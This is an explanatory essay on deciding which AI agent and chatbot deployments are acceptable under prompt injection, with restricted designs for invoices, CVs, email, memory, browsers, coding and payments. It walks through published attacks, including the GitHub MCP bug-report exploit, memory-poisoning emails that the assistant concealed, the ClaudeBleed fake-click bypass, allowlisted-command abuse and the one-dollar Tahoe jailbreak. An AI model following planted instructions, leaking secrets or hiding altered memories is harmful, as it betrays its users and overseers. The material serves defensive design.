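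The evidence is thin. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a gap of 19 hijacked tasks to 11, out of 40 that the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. The larger collection also did worse in two of three other comparisons, but only by one or two tasks, and did better by one task in the third. The study compares collections from two different tools, so it doesn't show that adding attacks to a given collection does harm.

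The number of attacks a vendor trained its model on is less informative than how many different kinds there were. The team's method rewards the attacking tool for finding new kinds. Models trained this way resisted nearly all prewritten attacks, but attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the tasks.

### Caps, delays and undo

Other safeguards lower the loss per success, the last term in the expected-loss formula, without changing the success rate. Spending caps and rate limits do this deterministically. The shop assistant that could pay out $864,000 in $50 refunds over a weekend could pay out at most $3,000 from Friday to Sunday if software allowed only 20 refunds a day. The limit has to be in the payment system, where nothing the model writes can change it, and it has to apply to the total across all customers and all copies of the assistant.

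A delay is also deterministic, but it reduces losses only if someone uses the time to catch false payments. If the shop holds large payments for a day, an attacker whom nobody notices still gets all the money when the day is over. If a clerk reviews the held payments and catches 80% of the false ones, the average loss falls by 80%, but the worst case stays the same.

Logging depends on people in the same way. A log can show that an assistant has opened 400 customer records since lunch, but somebody has to act on it to protect the remaining records. The software that runs the tools should write the log, since a hijacked model could leave things out. Even if nobody reads the log in time, the company can use it afterwards to find out whom to warn.

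Undo can make an agent's serious mistakes minor, and programmers rely on it heavily. One participant in Salerno and colleagues' study mentioned using backups and the version-control program Git to recover from an agent's mistakes. The agent must not be able to delete the backups, and someone has to notice the damage while a good copy still exists. In Wu and colleagues' test, an agent that could reverse its own changes did so in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. Undo also works only on systems the deployer controls, so a company can restore a deleted file but can't take back a password the agent has sent to a stranger.

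### How much credit to give each safeguard

The table shows how much each safeguard should count when a deployer works out an application's worst case and its expected loss.

| Safeguard | In the worst case | In the expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caps, rate limits and other deterministic limits | Full credit, if the deployer has tested them and the model can't change them | Full credit |
| Undo | Credit only for harm the deployer has practised reversing and would notice in time | The share of harm it would reverse |
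| Delays and logging | None | The share of harm that the people assigned to look would stop |
| Approval of routine requests | None | The share people catch in a realistic test, with harmful requests rare |
| Approval of a rare action, using a fact the attacker couldn't write | Treat it as the same person doing the job without the model | The same person's usual error rate |
| Filters, action classifiers and training | None | Their combined effect against an attacker who adapts |

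The version of the shop's assistant that can pay suppliers has an expected loss of $500,000 a year. A classifier that stopped 93% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would reduce this to $35,000, far less than the $600,000 the assistant saves, but the shop could still go bankrupt. Five fraudulent payments of $250,000 would be enough, and an attacker who found one message that worked could send it five times in an afternoon. The shop should have a clerk call the supplier before any large payment to a new account, and cap the total that the assistant can pay out in a day. It can then use the classifier to reduce the remaining losses.

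## Which tasks are acceptable when outsiders can plant instructions?

If a hidden sentence hijacks a model that sorts invoices, the attacker can get a file in front of an accountant. The same sentence may get the attacker into a user's mailbox if the model operates that user's browser. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compared obvious and restricted designs for ten applications, and outsiders can plant text in seven of them. Most of the seven become acceptable with fairly modest changes. For more dangerous jobs, the best evidence comes from attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025 and 2026.

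### Invoices, reviews and databases

Suppose an assistant collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. It reads files from every supplier, so any supplier can plant instructions in one. If the same model reads the files and sends the email, an attacker can use a planted instruction to make it send him other documents. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice, the attacker can at worst get his own file sent to the accountants, as a real invoice would be.

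As a quick way to discount what an attacker could do without the model, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues repeatedly ask whether he could get the same result by submitting something the system is supposed to accept. If he could, the model has given him no new power, however easy it is to fool.

The comparison holds only if real invoices are still handled as before. If accountants used to check each invoice against an order, and the company drops that check because software has already sorted the files, an attacker who gets a fake invoice past the software could collect the amount on it. The accountants may also use a model of their own, which the forwarded file could hijack. Using the assistant is acceptable as long as it only sorts invoices and doesn't replace the accountants' checks.

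Product reviews are similar. A shopper asks for the best toaster, and a model reads the reviews and lists each product's good and bad points. If it reads them all together, an instruction planted in one review can make it recommend a different toaster. Making the model quote its evidence helps only partly, because quotations praising one product don't show why the model left out another. In the restricted design, a separate model reads each review and ticks fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and software counts the ticks.

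Suppose 140 of a toaster's 200 reviews, or 70%, earn the tick for "easy to use". One hostile review raises that to 141 of 201, or 70.1%. To reach 80%, the attacker needs x fake reviews, where

(140 + x) / (200 + x) = 0.8, so x = 100.

A hundred ordinary fake reviews would do the same, and shops already have to fight those. A toaster with only four reviews is easier to promote, but the hidden instruction still does no more than a fake review could. The shopper does lose some detail, because the summary omits any complaint that fits no category.

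When a model answers employees' questions from a database, the attacker may be the employee asking or a customer who wrote part of a record, such as a delivery note. A simple design gives the model full access and lets it run code, so either of them could steal or destroy data. Three limits prevent most of this. The model's queries run with the employee's own read-only rights, code for charts runs in a sandbox with no network access, and no model reads the rows that come back, including the customer's note. An employee who jailbreaks the model then gets records he could already look up.

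The model also can't see the result, so the user has to notice if it searched the wrong table. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks for the distribution of salaries in a department. If he may see the distribution but not individual salaries, his account must return only grouped figures, because the model can fetch any row that the account can. The database should also stop very long queries, which an attacker could use to stall it.

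### CV screening

Suppose a recruiter puts 200 CVs into one prompt and asks for the best ten. Any applicant can plant instructions in their CV, such as to rank them first or to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. If a separate model reads each CV, applicants can't change their rivals' scores. Each model fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, or scores the CV against set criteria, and software then ranks the applicants.

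Recruiters often want written comparisons too. If a model writes these by reading the top ten CVs together, the attack is possible again, because an applicant can get into the top ten by tailoring a CV to the public job advertisement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model that has seen only the recruiter's request and the advertisement write a sentence with gaps, such as "candidate X has Y more years of experience than the others". Software then fills the gaps from the separate fields.

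An applicant can still give himself a false top score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a particularly good-looking CV could also rise in the ranking, but this comparison is weaker than the one with invoices. An interviewer can ask about the claims in a good-looking CV. Hidden instructions to give full marks are easy to add, leave the visible CV unchanged and contain no claims to ask about.

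The company loses little, perhaps an hour on a pointless interview. But if there are ten interview places, the applicant who would have come tenth loses hers and never finds out why. If 20 of the 200 applicants plant instructions, they could take all ten places. The harm is limited, but most of it falls on people who never agreed to the risk, so it is debatable whether this use is acceptable.

A company can reduce the unfairness by giving the model only the text that a human reader would see, having it extract facts instead of assigning scores, and showing the recruiter the line each fact came from. Recruiters who skim 200 CVs are unfair too, so a system like this could be an improvement if it only decides which CVs a person reads first. It is much harder to defend if it rejects people automatically.

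### Files and bookings

A user might ask a file assistant to find all tax documents and move them into one folder. Anyone whose file ends up on the computer can plant instructions in it, even in the file's name. If the model can run any command, a single downloaded file could make it delete the user's files or send them to someone else.

In the restricted design, a separate model decides whether each file concerns tax, and software moves the selected files to a tax folder. Instructions planted in a file can cause the model to select that file wrongly, but not other files. This is usually harmless, but the risk depends on who can open the folder. If it is shared with an outside accountant, for instance, wrongly selecting a private file would expose it. Software should fix the destination before any model reads a file, and it should never overwrite anything.

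Some requests give the attacker more opportunity to plant instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention an assistant that identifies songs through an online service and renames the files by artist and title. An outsider may have written the text in each new name, and another agent could read it later. Software should limit the length of these names and the characters they can contain, and any agent that reads them should still treat them as untrusted.

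A booking assistant reads hotels' own descriptions. A hotel could use its description to instruct the assistant to always book that hotel, choose the expensive suite, or copy the user's data into the comments field. A calendar invitation with tiny white text could make the assistant show a link that leaks the user's other appointments.

A restricted hotel-booking assistant gets only free and busy times from the calendar, makes its plan from the user's request alone, and uses a separate model to rate each hotel. Software can take the price from the booking system and compare it with the user's limit. A hotel that plants instructions can still win a rating it doesn't deserve, but a flattering description might have done the same. This risk is tolerable if the user can cancel the booking.

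If many people share the service, they may also use it against each other. For example, a user might ask to book a table and also ask whether his friend John has any bookings this week. A filter that checks whether requests are about bookings could let this through. The assistant should have only the access rights of the user making the request, so that it can't look up John's bookings.

### Email and calendars

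Email is a harder case than an ordinary submission. Anyone can write to Maria, but without a model, the sender can only try to persuade her. A hijacked assistant could send the attacker her mail, write to colleagues in her name, or hide a message she needs. The deployer has to remove the assistant's ability to do these things, and how far it can do so depends on what Maria asks for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give three sample requests.

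One acceptable task is summarising the status of a project from recent emails. The model doesn't need to be able to send anything, so if software removes links and images, an attacker can only make the summary wrong.

Another task is to tell Maria's regular collaborators that she will be on vacation. Software can draw up the list of collaborators, and the message comes from Maria's request. The list should depend on how many emails she sends each person, because if it depended on how many she receives, a stranger who sent her thirty in a week would learn that she is away.

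The hardest task is replying to an email with the information the sender wants, because even a fixed plan lets the assistant read private mail and write to the sender. Here the assistant should write a draft, software should remove invisible characters, and Maria should decide whether to send it.

Drafts of mail inside the company need this review too, because a hijacked assistant could ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert. Reviewing only external mail would stop leaks to outsiders but not these requests. Reviewing drafts is awkward when a smartwatch reads them aloud, so a voice assistant should probably be able to do less than one used at a desk.

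Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that planning in advance will make an email assistant only slightly less useful. The later test of FIDES suggests a larger loss, though better models may have reduced it since. For most people, that loss seems acceptable in exchange for an assistant that can't leak their emails.

Outsiders can also plant instructions in the tools themselves. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs. A tool advertised as offering a random fact of the day later changed its own description. The new description instructed the agent to use a separate WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, to send his message history to the attacker's number. A deployer should therefore freeze each tool's description when approving the tool and check any later change.

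### Assistants that remember

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write emails that plant false memories in the notes an assistant saves for later sessions. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant stored the false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of it.

Their attacker can send only one email and gets no feedback. He doesn't know which model the victim uses or how she has set it up, so he practises on an imitation assistant. The training rewarded emails that made the assistant store the memory while its visible reply still looked normal. The team then sent new emails through a real mail server into inboxes that held harmless messages too. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against an agent built on Anthropic's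 Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

*Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (Antipov, 2026) reports that these rates apply when the assistant checks mail in the background. The false memories could lead to dangerous health advice, distorted financial information or changed security settings. One filter missed 92% of the emails, and a monitor of the agent's actions missed 93% of the attacks. Even a model trained to ignore outside commands stored the false information 49% of the time.

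OpenClaw objected to the way Zhang and colleagues had set up its software. They hadn't tested the design it recommends, in which a separate agent, with no access to memory, files or the command line, reads untrusted mail and passes on only a summary. This design is much better, but the summary is free text, so a hijacked agent could still write that Maria wants a certain supplier paid on the day its invoices arrive, and the main assistant might well remember that.

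OpenClaw also pointed to a public challenge in which thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, which the study had left out because of its cost. The result is a reason to expect lower rates with stronger models, but it doesn't directly answer the study's findings, because a model that reliably withholds secrets may still accept a false statement about its user as true.

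Under a stricter rule, software blocks all writing to memory once a session has read an outsider's text, unless the user approves the exact entry. This is one of the better uses of human approval, since Maria knows her own preferences. OpenClaw is considering such confirmations, along with records of where each memory came from. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) proposes a different defence against a similar attack through emails and calendar invitations, but evaluates it only against attackers who didn't know about the defence, so the results are hard to rely on.

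OpenClaw warns in its documentation that if several people can message one tool-using agent, each of them can steer it. A team should give each person a separate agent, or give the shared one only the powers that every member has.

### Browser agents logged in to a user's accounts

A browser agent reads the pages its user visits, so anyone who writes a comment, buys an advertisement or sends an email can plant instructions. It acts through the user's logins, so the worst it can do is the worst the user could do on any site where they are logged in. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome are the best documented.

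Anthropic tested the product with 123 attacks in 29 scenarios before its pilot in August 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without extra safeguards and 11.2% succeeded with them. In one attack, an email said messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking for confirmation.

Since then, researchers have also found several flaws in the software around the model. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes one that let a malicious website put prompts into the assistant without a click. Anthropic fixed it in early 2026, when the Chrome Web Store listed more than 3 million users for the extension. In late April, the security firm LayerX reported another flaw, ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome trusted any request from the claude.ai website without checking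 which script had made it, so another browser extension could control the assistant.

Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the firm Manifold Security had found a way around this:

1. The user installs another extension that may run scripts on claude.ai.
2. That extension creates a button for one of the nine tasks and fakes a click on it.
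3. Claude for Chrome doesn't check whether a person clicked, and opens the task. Three of the nine read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.
4. By default, the user still has to approve the task. If she has switched on "Act without asking", it runs immediately.

The fake click took six lines of code. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and it was still present in the 7 July version. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier fix changed which requests could be made but not who could make them. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, since the other extension has no right to read the user's mail but gets access through Claude.

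The flaw worked whether the assistant ran on Opus, Sonnet or Fable, so no improvement to the model would have helped. The problem also extended beyond one company. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported that researchers had used one extension to hijack AI features in five browser products, including Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge. Some of the demonstrated attacks could reach files, sensors and browser data.

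The damage can also spread beyond the browser. On 4 November 2026, Weizman described a flaw in Claude Dispatch, which lets people send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer, in *ThisBash Escape*. A browser extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, even from a different machine signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share the design.

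Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations, and the extension attacks require the user to install something malicious first. They still matter when deciding whether a task is acceptable, because a published attack success rate covers only planted text that a model reads. A deployer who uses a published rate of 0.1% in the expected-loss formula leaves out the risk from bugs in the software that passes requests to the model.

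A browser agent can be used with restricted access. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts, and Anthropic lets companies limit the agent to approved sites. A password manager can fill in logins so that the model never sees the passwords. An attacker can then misuse only the sites the agent can still reach.

The same page strongly advises against using the agent for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data, or sites with other people's personal information. That rules out most people's email. Anthropic's announcement promotes the product for internal dashboards and vendor portals, but a company that follows the safety advice strictly may be unable to use it on many of its dashboards.

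A browser agent is acceptable in a separate profile for work that someone can undo, such as collecting prices or filling in a draft form. It isn't acceptable in a profile that is logged in to the user's main email or bank account. Email is especially risky because websites send password-reset links there, so an agent that can read the mailbox may be able to get into many other accounts.

### Coding agents that hold secrets and can publish

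Programmers let agents read bug reports, documentation and other people's code, all of which strangers can write. An agent that can also read private code or keys and publish to the internet has all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* demonstrated the danger on 26 May 2025 with GitHub's official server for agents.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent worked through the user's own account, so it could reach his private projects as well as his public one. The attacker filed a bug report on the public project. As quoted by Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, it said that the project was amazing but its author wasn't widely recognised, and asked for a fix that began with reading the README file of all his projects. When the user had his agent look at the project's bug reports, it followed these instructions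 and leaked private information.

The bug report reads like a clumsy attempt to help, which helps explain why a filter might miss it. The server itself had no bug to fix. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers called the problem architectural. Users could avoid it by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow".

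That August, GitHub (2025) began blocking passwords and other credentials in tool calls that involve public projects. This closes off an important way to steal keys, but it wouldn't stop an agent from publishing the plans for an unreleased product, because the plans contain no credentials.

Some companies run agents automatically whenever a stranger files a bug report, so nobody approves what the agent does. In December 2025, according to SmarterArticles, Rein Daelman of Aikido Security showed the risk by filing a report with hidden instructions on the public project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The agent ran commands that leaked the project's keys for Gemini, GitHub and Google Cloud. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

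Lists of safe commands give less protection than they seem to. In October 2025, Will Vandevanter of the security firm Trail of Bits got agents to run his code through commands that the agents' developers had pre-approved, such as `git` and `grep`. The agents checked the name of each command but not its options, and some options start other programs. Becca Lynch of Nvidia proposed a code change that added a malicious package to a project's list of requirements. When the coding tool Cursor installed the packages, the attacker's program ran too.

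Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a hijacked agent doesn't have to do anything suspicious. It can mention a malicious package in the code, which the programmer may then install when the program fails to run. Their strictest design shows the agent only formal descriptions of outside code. Few programmers would accept this, because it also hides explanations and examples from the agent.

A more practical design gives the agent one project in a sandbox, with no keys, no access to other projects, and network access only to approved package sources. The agent can only propose changes. A person reviews each one, and a separate system tests and publishes it. An attacker can still get the agent to write a hidden flaw, but open-source maintainers already face this risk because anyone can submit code, and they know they have to review it. Reviewers should treat the agent's code the same way, even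 when it's submitted under a colleague's name.

Coding agents are acceptable with those limits, and their benefits are large. An agent that reads public bug reports, holds keys and can publish is unacceptable. If a company wants an agent to process bug reports automatically, it can limit the agent to choosing labels from a fixed list.

### Agents that move money

The important restriction on a payment agent is where it can send money. Suppose it can refund customers only to the card they paid with, up to $50 each and $1,000 a day in total. Outsiders who aren't customers get nothing, and dishonest customers can take at most $1,000 a day, a loss many shops can accept.

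Paying suppliers is riskier, but a company can restrict it. Software might allow payments only to accounts already on file, only when the amount matches an order, and only up to a daily total. A dishonest supplier could still get paid for goods he hasn't delivered, but he might fool a clerk in the same way, and the company knows who he is.

An agent that can add a new account and pay it has no such limits. One convincing email could cost the company its whole balance, and it may never get the money back. No attack success rate published so far is low enough to make this task acceptable unless a clerk first checks the new account with the supplier.

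Shopping through a browser falls in between. A planted review has already made Claude for Chrome order a product its user hadn't asked for. A prepaid card with a low limit keeps the loss small, and most shops accept returns. Anthropic forbids the agent to trade stocks. It also says users remain responsible for any purchases the agent makes, so users have a good reason to set the card's limit themselves.

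### Should deployers wait?

Developers argue that successful attacks are becoming rare. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports that no attack from the original pilot's test succeeded against the company's newest models, so it retired that test. In a harder test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5 without safeguards. With safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

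Many companies depend on old systems and supplier websites that no other software connects to, so employees spend hours every week copying data between them. An agent that uses a browser can take over that work immediately. A company that waits for perfect protection has to keep paying employees to do it.

Willison (2025) called the pilot's 11.2% attack success rate "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. The rate has since fallen a long way. But if 3 million users' agents each faced one attack a year, attackers would hijack 336,000 of them at 11.2% and still hijack 9,000 at 0.3%.

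The low rate may not last, either. In Anthropic's November 2025 test, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its best safeguards. In the August 2026 test, 16.7% succeeded against the same model with the strongest safeguards from November 2025. The tests differ in several ways, including how they count attacks, but much of the increase probably comes from better attacks.

Attackers are also becoming more active. The security company Check Point detected about five times as many planted instructions in May 2026 as in March, according to a report cited by SmarterArticles. That figure includes attacks that failed, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within about ten days in July.

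Willison's demand for complete reliability is too strict for many of these jobs, since it would rule out even an agent that can lose at most $50. It is about right for an agent that can empty a bank account or publish a company's secrets. The developers' figures justify using browser and coding agents now for tasks where someone can undo the worst outcome. Deployers should wait for designs that limit the damage before using them for other tasks.

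The table gives a verdict for each task, assuming that an attack succeeds.

| Task | Who can plant text | Worst action in a simple design | What a restricted design leaves the attacker | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting invoices | Anyone who can send a file | Sends him private files | His file reaches an accountant | Acceptable if people still check before paying |
| Summarising reviews | Any reviewer | Promotes or discredits any product | One more review of one product | Acceptable |
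| Answering questions from a database | The asker, or anyone whose words are in a record | Steals or deletes records | Records the asker may already read | Acceptable with the asker's own read-only rights |
| Screening CVs | Any applicant | Ranks him first and his rivals last | A false score for himself | Contestable, because other applicants bear the harm |
| Organising files | Anyone whose file is on the computer | Deletes or leaks files | His file ends up in the wrong folder | Acceptable after redesign |
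| Booking travel | Hotels, or anyone who can send an invitation | Leaks the calendar or overspends | An undeserved rating | Acceptable after redesign, with a price limit |
| Handling email and calendars | Anyone who can write to the user | Leaks the mailbox or writes in her name | False summaries and drafts | Acceptable after redesign, if she reviews replies that use private mail |
| Remembering facts for later | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | Acts on a false memory for months | Entries the user wrongly approves | Acceptable only if outside text can't enter memory unapproved |
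| Browsing with the user's logins | Any website, advertiser or sender, or a malicious extension | Takes over her accounts | Misuse of a few low-value sites | Acceptable in a separate profile, but not with her main email or bank |
| Writing code | Anyone who files a bug report or publishes a package | Publishes secrets or runs hostile code | A hidden flaw that reviewers may miss | Acceptable in a sandbox, but not with both secrets and the power to publish |
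| Moving money | Anyone who can send a message or an invoice | Empties the account | A capped loss to a known payee | Acceptable with caps and known payees, but not if the agent can add new ones alone |

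## Which public chatbots are acceptable when the user is the attacker?

The most likely attacker of a shop's support chatbot is its own user, and the shop should expect an attack to succeed eventually. If software limits the chatbot to that customer's own access rights, as with the booking assistant that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the customer can't reach other customers' data, even if the model follows every instruction they give it.

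The remaining harm comes from what the chatbot writes. It can embarrass the company, make false promises, break laws on giving advice, or injure the user. It can also help the user attack other people with a weapon or a computer virus, but that is mainly a problem for whoever releases the model.

### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website to agree with anything the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. Bakke posted the screenshots, but the dealer didn't sell him the car.

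In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a "screenshot attack", the user gets the system to write something off-topic, funny or rude about the company and then publishes it. The harm is fairly small because anyone can fake such a screenshot in a few minutes. A real one differs only in that other people can reproduce the output. The damage is greater in fields like healthcare and finance, where the law may restrict what a company can say about its competitors.

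The worst the dealer risked was embarrassment, because the chatbot couldn't sell anything. If it could have set a price and taken payment, Bakke might have got his car. A shop's checkout should therefore charge the price listed in its database, whatever anyone wrote in the chat.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about products and can file returns, cancel orders and book installations. The obvious defence, a classifier that rejects messages that aren't about furniture, can be bypassed because it classifies each message as a whole. A user can ask for the width of a sofa and, in the same message, for a poem about how bad the shop is.

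A stricter design has a list of requests that an honest customer might make. Software turns the customer's message and each listed request into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely two vectors a and b point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

If the closest request scores above a threshold, the software carries out that request and sends back the result. This is a form of the action-selector pattern, and like other forms it fails honest customers whose requests aren't on the list. An attacker who wants a poem can still craft a message that matches the wrong request, but he might only get a link to his own last order.

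Some results need tidying up before a customer reads them, and the model that tidies them could follow an instruction in the customer's message. Context minimisation prevents this by keeping the message out of that model's context. At a car dealer, for example, the model that writes the reply would see the current offers but not the customer's demand for a huge discount.

The shop also needs to block links and images that lead to outside servers, because a customer may paste in a prompt that someone else wrote to steal his data. With these limits, a customer-service chatbot is acceptable even if a hostile user controls everything the model writes. The user can run up the shop's bill by using the chatbot as a free general assistant, but limiting the number and length of messages caps the cost.

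### When the company has to keep the promise

A chatbot's false promises can do more than embarrass the company that runs it. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

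In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had denied liability for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

Moffatt asked an ordinary question, without jailbreaking the chatbot, and relied on its wrong answer. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer reasonably relied on the false statement. Bakke could hardly have argued that he relied on words he had dictated himself. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a court might treat subtler manipulation differently, so a company should keep its chat logs to show who wrote what.

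These losses usually suit the expected-loss approach. Suppose a chatbot serves 200,000 customers a year and falsely promises $650 to one in 10,000. Keeping all 20 promises would cost the company $13,000. Refusing to honour them would be a mistake, because the loss would then fall on customers like Moffatt, who did nothing wrong.

### Medicines

The company's tolerance for loss is a poor guide to whether a chatbot that answers questions about medicines is acceptable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider one that answers from the medicines' package leaflets. They treat the leaflets as trusted because the industry is heavily regulated, which leaves the user as the attacker.

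The rules vary by country, and some are surprisingly strict. The chatbot may have to avoid any statement about competitors and use only information from the leaflet. If a woman taking the antidepressant sertraline asks whether she can take paracetamol for a headache, even telling her to ask a doctor could be a problem, because that is medical advice and may not be in the leaflet. If she asks whether a drug will make her feel sick, "no" is wrong if the leaflet mentions a slight chance of it.

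A model that writes its own answers can break all of these rules, with or without a jailbreak. Citing the leaflet helps readers check an answer but doesn't stop a user from persuading the model to give an unlawful one. In the safer design, the model only finds the relevant passages and software displays them. If the model can output only paragraph numbers, every sentence the user reads comes from the leaflet. Another version has a model summarise the chosen passages without seeing the question. This is easier to read, but the summary can say there is no chance of something when the leaflet says there is a slight one.

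Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive. No court has tested that claim yet. A chatbot that can only display a medication's leaflet couldn't have written that schedule.

Quoting doesn't guarantee a complete answer, though. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user can persuade the model to ignore certain criteria and leave out a drug's contraindications, which are the conditions or other medicines that make it unsafe for someone. Every displayed sentence would be true, but the answer as a whole could be dangerous. It could also harm people other than the user, for example if he forwards it to his mother. An honest user could get the same result by accident if she writes that she only wants to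 know the dose.

Software can fix most of this by displaying the contraindications with every answer, whatever the model selects. This makes the answers longer, and some people will skip the warnings, as they do with the paper leaflet. With that addition, the leaflet chatbot seems acceptable, since a jailbreak gives the user true excerpts from a document he already has.

### A model between patient and doctor

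Diagnosis is harder because the answer depends on what the patient writes. In the system that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a model summarises the patient's symptoms and searches a medical database. If it finds no suitable answer, it sends the question to a doctor. It then explains the result to the patient in plain language.

A hostile patient could make the model attribute statements to the doctor that the doctor never made, and the clinic might face legal trouble over advice that no doctor gave. The table shows how much each design still lets such a patient do.

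| What the model reads when it writes the explanation | What a hostile patient can still do |
| --- | --- |
| His message and the diagnosis | Dictate the explanation |
| A model's free-text summary of his symptoms, and the diagnosis | Plant an instruction that survives in the summary |
| The diagnosis alone | Distort the summary that the doctor or the database search receives |
| Symptoms in fixed fields, and the diagnosis | Report false symptoms |

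A doctor who reads the summary would probably notice an obvious instruction in it, but an attacker can hide one in characters that people can't see. A database search wouldn't detect either kind. Fixed fields, such as fever (yes or no) and days since it began, leave no room for an instruction. The patient can then only lie about his symptoms, which he could also do to a doctor on the telephone.

Some honest patients, however, will have symptoms that don't fit any of the fields, so the form should have an option that sends them straight to a doctor. The system is acceptable if a doctor handles everything the database doesn't clearly answer. It would be much harder to defend if the clinic removed the doctor to save money, since the model's mistakes would then reach patients directly.

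### Raine v. OpenAI

A company can design a leaflet chatbot to give only a narrow range of answers, but general assistants and companion bots, which simulate a friend or partner, are useful because they can talk about almost anything. Some of their users are children, and some are in crisis.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that his family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Fortune (2025), he first used ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. The family alleges that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources but often didn't, and provided information about suicide methods. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

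OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Storyboard18 reports that OpenAI also argued he had bypassed its protective measures, which its terms of use forbid. In the filing, quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI blames the harm at least partly on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

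The court hasn't settled this dispute. On 3 February 2026, a judge combined the case with 11 others, over the family's opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned, without deciding who was at fault (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In July, lawyers told the new judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

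The litigation was still growing in October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe four more private suits that lawyers expected to join the California proceeding. Eight state attorneys general also sued in their own courts, mainly over what they call unfounded safety claims. They complain, among other things, that users can easily get around some of the guardrails.

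Whatever the courts decide about fault, a company has to expect that some users will circumvent its safeguards. OpenAI tests its own models for jailbreaks, and testers have been finding them for years. The 100 referrals also show the limits of a probabilistic safeguard, because although each may have been the right answer at the time, none restricted what ChatGPT could write in its next message.

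### Monitoring and time limits

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring companies to watch for danger. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires chatbot operators to monitor conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and take steps to prevent self-harm, according to CalMatters (2025). WSHU (2025) reports that New York's law on companion bots also requires companies to find ways to detect such signs.

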